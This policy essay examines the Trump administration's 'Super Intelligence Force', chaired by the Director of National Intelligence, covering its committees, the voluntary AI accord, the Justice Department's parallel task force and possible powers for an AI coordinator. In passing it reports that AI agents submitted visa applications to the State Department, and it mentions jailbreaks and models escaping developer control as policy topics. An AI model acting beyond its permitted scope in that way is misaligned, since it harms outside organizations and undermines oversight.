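The Force's legal basis is unclear. Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on September 29. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in most official documents, and that Trump announced the Force separately five days later. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* describes the order the same way, and notes that Trump's social media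 post about the Force gave no indication of its authority. ExecutiveGov writes that the order directed the Force's formation, but it is probably mistaken.

Agencies have at least followed the instruction on wording. Air Force Materiel Command now has a "data and super intelligence officer", according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Agencies give up very little by renaming an official, so this is weak evidence that they would give up people or money.

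Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted a charter at its first meeting, on October 15, which set a 120-day deadline. By around February 12, 2027, the Force must give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. According to the White House's account of the meeting, relayed in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the group itself was established for 120 days. Unless Trump extends it, the coordinator may cease to exist just as agencies receive its recommendations.

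### What is it doing?

The leaders divided the work at the first meeting:

- Michael leads a committee on incident reporting and the government's response.
- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and corporate responsibility, which brings together the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, oversee the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that six AI companies signed on September 29.

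Sacks leads a study of the risks. The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last subject could cover models that escape their developers' control, a problem that Trump's June order on AI security assigned to no one. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

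These assignments give important jobs to people who are wary of oversight. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight through Commerce's voluntary model reviews, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules could slow development or reduce competition. Michael is now designing the incident reporting system, and Sacks is studying the risks. Skeptics may more readily accept a reporting rule that Michael helped write, but he could also make it very weak. Clayton has to settle these differences among his own vice chairs before he can persuade anyone else.

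Michael's committee is supposed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Force's leaders have already told companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the Force itself cannot punish companies. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing.

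Clayton has also tried giving a company direct instructions. According to MeriTalk, he said that after Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the Force told the company to help the affected organizations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. Anthropic had already come forward, so the case does not show what would happen with a company that had not disclosed an incident.

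Kupor wants the government to verify companies' safety claims. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that outside auditors could report to corporate boards while officials could still check compliance and pursue enforcement. Curi writes that Kupor and other officials think such audits have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight. Securities law mainly protects investors, so this may be true for a company that misleads its shareholders, but the people harmed by a dangerous model may own no shares.

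Most recently, on December 3, members of the Force met with the companies that signed the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company promised to have its own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by the same day. If they keep to this schedule, the Force will have less than two weeks to examine the results before its 120 days end.

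These dates are the Force's clearest product so far. They do not make the accord enforceable, but they make it easier to check, because an outsider can see whether a company has hired an auditor.

### How do its powers compare with the DNI's?

Most accounts of the charter come from the press and the White House's summary of the first meeting. In the table, "absent" means that the Force would need a statute that Congress has not passed. "Undisclosed" means that Trump could have granted some version of the power, but the public accounts do not mention it.

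| Power | What the DNI has | What the Force has |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Determines the national intelligence budget | Undisclosed; agencies have no common AI budget |
| Moving money between departments | Limited amounts, with the approval of the president's budget office | Absent |
| Moving staff | No power since December 2025 | Undisclosed; no announced right to demand staff |
| Appointments | Can block candidates to lead several agencies | Absent as a legal right; Trump could still ask Clayton's opinion |
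| Binding directives | Can issue them to intelligence agencies | Undisclosed; the Force's announced task is to make recommendations |
| Agencies' data | Entitled to see nearly all national intelligence | Undisclosed |
| Companies' data | No general right | Absent; the Force is developing a notification system |
| Access to the president | Principal intelligence adviser | Present; reports to the president and chief of staff |

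The vice chairs' own powers partly fill these gaps. The FTC can demand documents from a company, and Kupor's agency can issue guidance on lending staff. The National Cyber Director's office had to wait for that agency's guidance when it tried to count the government's cybersecurity workers, so Kupor's membership could save time. But a task force chair cannot order the FTC to open a case, and if Ferguson or Kupor leaves, his successor may have other priorities.

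Clayton also keeps his powers as DNI. He can make foreign AI programs a higher priority for spies, and he could include more money for AI testing at the NSA in the next national intelligence budget. He cannot do the same for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. This might gradually move AI work toward the intelligence agencies, because those are the budgets he can change. The argument over whether the NSA or CAISI should test models would then be settled partly by who happens to chair the Force.

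### How did the Justice Department respond?

Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of October 13, two days before Clayton's group first met. The department announced it in November. According to ExecutiveGov, it replaces an AI task force that the previous attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced in January, and takes over the earlier group's staff and open matters. Two of Blanche's senior officials chair it on his behalf. The FBI, the National Security Division and six other parts of the department send representatives.

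Clayton gets one point of contact for a department with dozens of prosecutors' offices. Blanche's new task force can also sort out overlapping investigations, which should spare Clayton from hearing two versions of the same case. But Blanche has given up very little. The task force recommends the department's enforcement priorities and comments on proposed laws. It can ask prosecutors to notify it of AI cases, but they can skip this in an emergency, such as when they might lose evidence. The memorandum does not require prosecutors to tell Clayton anything.

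There is good reason to keep control of cases inside the department, since few people would want an intelligence chief, or a task force that reports to the White House, deciding whom to prosecute. Even notification within the department tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another office to approach, according to National Law Review.

Blanche's task force could be as useful to Clayton as the FBI's intelligence directorate was to the DNI after 2004, if it turns his requests into instructions that prosecutors follow. But it could also delay those requests.

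Some duties already overlap. Stephen Weiss, one of the two officials who run the Justice Department's group, says the department plans to strengthen routine reporting on AI risks, which is also the job of Michael's committee at the Force. Ferguson's committee coordinates the Justice Department and the FTC, while Blanche's coordinates the Justice Department's own divisions. Unless the groups agree on one form and one address for incident reports, a company may have to work out which one to contact.

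### Should the DNI also coordinate AI policy?

The 2004 reformers took the CIA away from the head of the intelligence community because one person could not do three jobs well. Trump has now given the DNI another job, as White House AI czar. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes this job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is far from the work Congress intended for a DNI.

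#### The case for it

The DNI already has cabinet-level rank and regular business with the president. A new AI official would have to build that standing. The National Cyber Director's experience suggests that a position in the White House organization does not guarantee it.

The DNI can also see secret information that matters for AI, such as intelligence on foreign hackers and the NSA's classified tests of models. If an American company reported that someone had stolen a model, Clayton could ask the intelligence agencies what they knew about the thief, while Ferguson and Kupor would have to ask Clayton.

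Clayton's background suits the AI job better than his title suggests. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term and later served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has pointed to how financial regulators developed risk models with the banks. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that he had received mostly positive reviews in Washington, but the Force had first met only four days earlier. A future DNI may instead have spent a whole career in espionage.

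#### The case against it

Advisers to George Tenet thought that a Director of Central Intelligence with too much to do usually neglected coordination. Clayton faces a similar choice. He is trying to rebuild an office that lost about half its staff, and the Force's subjects include banks, farms, transportation, power plants and the water supply. He could probably manage both jobs for 120 days. A permanent second job would be much harder, because he would have to turn back to intelligence during a war or after an attack, when AI incidents would be no less frequent.

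Sending AI incident reports to the DNI's office would also create a privacy problem. The reports may contain people's conversations with a chatbot, company files or medical records, and Vietnam-era barriers were meant to keep such information about Americans away from intelligence agencies. Michael's committee could avoid this problem by having a civilian agency receive the reports and pass on only those that involve foreign spies or classified systems. Sending the reports to the Pentagon, where Michael works, would not avoid it.

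The DNI also leads agencies that want to use the models. If the NSA wanted to keep a model's hacking method secret and CISA wanted to warn hospitals about it, Clayton would have to decide between them while being responsible for the intelligence the method could produce.

A regulator sometimes has to deliver bad news. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). A DNI whose influence depends on the president's favor might be more hesitant than commissioners with fixed terms to tell him that a popular product is dangerous.

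The double role makes sense for a short study, where rank and access to classified information are useful and Clayton does not have to regulate anyone. The objections become more serious if the Force becomes a permanent office that receives incident reports and judges companies.

### Which powers would be worth adding?

Kupor told Curi that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among agencies. If so, someone will have to coordinate them. The DNI's record offers some evidence about six powers such a coordinator might have.

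#### Compulsory incident reports

The best precedent is Directive 501 of January 2009, which gave intelligence agencies less say over who needed to see their reports. AI companies now decide who needs to know about their own incidents. A reporting law could require a company to notify one federal office within, say, 72 hours of discovering that a model had entered a system without permission.

Before the Christmas Day attempt of the same year, analysts had the reports but nobody followed up every lead. The law should therefore also name the agency that must act on each type of report. Otherwise, a report about a batch of false visa applications might go into a database that nobody at the State Department has time to read.

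Companies would have to spend money on compliance, and might report every trivial fault to protect themselves. Their reports would also contain trade secrets and descriptions of weaknesses that hackers would want. A general duty to report, with penalties, would almost certainly need a statute. For now, the government can ask for reports under the accord, and the FTC can demand documents in particular investigations.

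#### Budget review

Trump could order agencies to show their AI spending plans to the Force before sending them to the president's budget office. President Bush went further in August 2004, when he issued an executive order giving the DCI authority over building the national intelligence budget. Melissa Hathaway's cybersecurity group also combined several agencies' budget requests into one and checked how the agencies spent the money.

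The review would have to happen before agencies divide up their funds. The drug policy office's comments often arrived after that point, and Clayton's could too. He would need a few staff who understood the agencies' programs well enough to notice when a department had relabeled ordinary software as AI safety.

An advisory review needs no new law, but the next president could cancel it. The coordinator would need a new law to direct the release of AI money after Congress has appropriated it, as the DNI does for the National Intelligence Program.

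#### A capped right to move funds

Tenet's 1998 declaration of war on al Qaeda is the strongest argument for the power to move money between agencies, because he could set a new priority but could not fund it from other agencies' budgets. An AI coordinator might face the same problem if agencies had planned the year's spending around hacking and a new model then proved unexpectedly good at designing pathogens.

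Federal law generally forbids moving money from one appropriation to another without statutory authority, so Congress would have to pass a statute to give the coordinator that power. Congress would also have to define which funds count as AI funding. The limit on how much the DNI can transfer is partly a percentage of a department's funds in the National Intelligence Program, and AI has no equivalent program.

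Congressional subcommittees might still refuse to support the transfers, as they eventually did with James Clapper's. A low ceiling on transfers would make the power easier for Congress to accept but less useful in an emergency.

#### Staff assignments

Twenty agencies lent senior executives to Hathaway's group, and those executives had a plan ready for Bush within six months. This is the best example in the DNI's record of borrowed staff producing something quickly, though Bush had personally asked for the work and later found new money for it.

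Agencies can already lend staff by agreement, and Trump could order agency heads to cooperate. A coordinator would need a statute to transfer staff from unwilling agencies on his own authority. Congress took that power away from the DNI in December 2025, so it seems unlikely to give it to an AI coordinator soon.

The agency that lends the staff has to do without them. Few government employees can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and taking ten of them from one laboratory may stop its work. Agencies will be tempted to send the people they would miss least. Clayton could reduce this problem by naming the skills he needs, letting supervisors at the Force contribute to the borrowed experts' performance reviews, and promising a return date.

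#### A deadline for settling disputes

Dennis Blair waited seven months for a ruling on who would represent him abroad, and Gabbard's dispute with the CIA went on for more than a year. In both cases the CIA could carry on as before. The revised order of 2008 set out where department heads could take objections to the DNI's directives, but that did not produce quick decisions.

AI disputes may move faster than this. Commerce's ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models began and ended within 18 days in June 2026. Trump could tell agencies to bring a disagreement to Wiles within a week and require a written answer within two more weeks. He could also set interim rules, such as requiring an agency to share a test result while it argues about who may publish it.

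The rule needs no statute and would require little except Wiles's time. The coordinator would risk losing disputes sooner, since a deadline would speed up written decisions like the one that went against Blair. But the deadline would still help the agencies and companies waiting to know whose instructions to follow.

This is probably the best power to add first, because Trump could create it immediately and it addresses the way Directors most often lost.

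#### A permanent staff

Several of Thomas Fingar's reforms ended once no senior official was finding staff for them, and the Force's reporting system could end for the same reason. It will need staff to answer the telephone and spot similar incidents in different companies' reports.

The AI coordinator's office would be weak if it relied on staff borrowed from other agencies. Bill Pulte sent 45 borrowed staff back to their agencies within days of becoming acting DNI. Permanent employees are harder to remove, and they remember what the office has already tried.

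Senator Tom Cotton objects that ODNI's coordinators end up coordinating with one another, and the same objection applies to an AI office. Such an office could start with about 70 people, roughly the size of the drug policy office, and hire more only when it has reports to read. The White House could place a small temporary staff in an existing office. An office meant to outlast this administration would need a statute and its own appropriation, and CAISI's troubles in 2026 show how easily the White House can redirect a body that has neither.

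### Moving 60 evaluators and $40 million

Suppose, with invented figures, that Clayton wants to move 60 model evaluators and $40 million from the Commerce Department to an Energy Department laboratory that tests for biological weapons risks. Of that money, $15 million is for the evaluators' pay and $25 million is for computing. Commerce has $600 million for AI work that year, and its secretary wants to keep both the people and the money.

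Under the Force's present terms, Clayton can ask the secretary to lend the evaluators. If the secretary refuses, Clayton can go to Wiles or Trump, but the Force has no announced deadline for a decision. Trump could order the loan, but he could not simply move the $40 million to the laboratory, because Congress appropriated it to Commerce. Commerce might be able to pay the laboratory for some testing under the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another, but only for work that Commerce's own appropriation covers. The laboratory could therefore have the evaluators but be unable to afford enough computing to run their tests.

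If Congress gave the AI coordinator the DNI's rules on money, the coordinator could move just under 5 percent of Commerce's $600 million in AI funds, or just under $30 million, without the secretary's consent. The coordinator would still need the budget office's approval and would have to consult both departments first. That money would cover the evaluators' pay and a little under $15 million of computing. Moving the full $40 million would require the secretary's agreement unless Commerce had more than $800 million in AI funds.

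However, the DNI's current rules would not allow the evaluators to be moved. The rules before December 2025 could have allowed it, and all 60 would have fit within the old limit of 100 transfers to a new intelligence center.

| | The $40 million | The 60 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| The Force's present terms | No general power to move it; Commerce may buy some services | By agreement, or if the president orders the loan |
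| DNI-style rules today | Just under $30 million without the secretary's consent | By agreement |
| DNI-style rules before December 2025 | Just under $30 million without the secretary's consent | Transfer for up to two years, with the budget office's approval |

Clayton could also ask Congress to put the $40 million in the Energy Department's next appropriation. That would avoid the ceiling, but the money might not arrive until after the Force's 120 days had ended.
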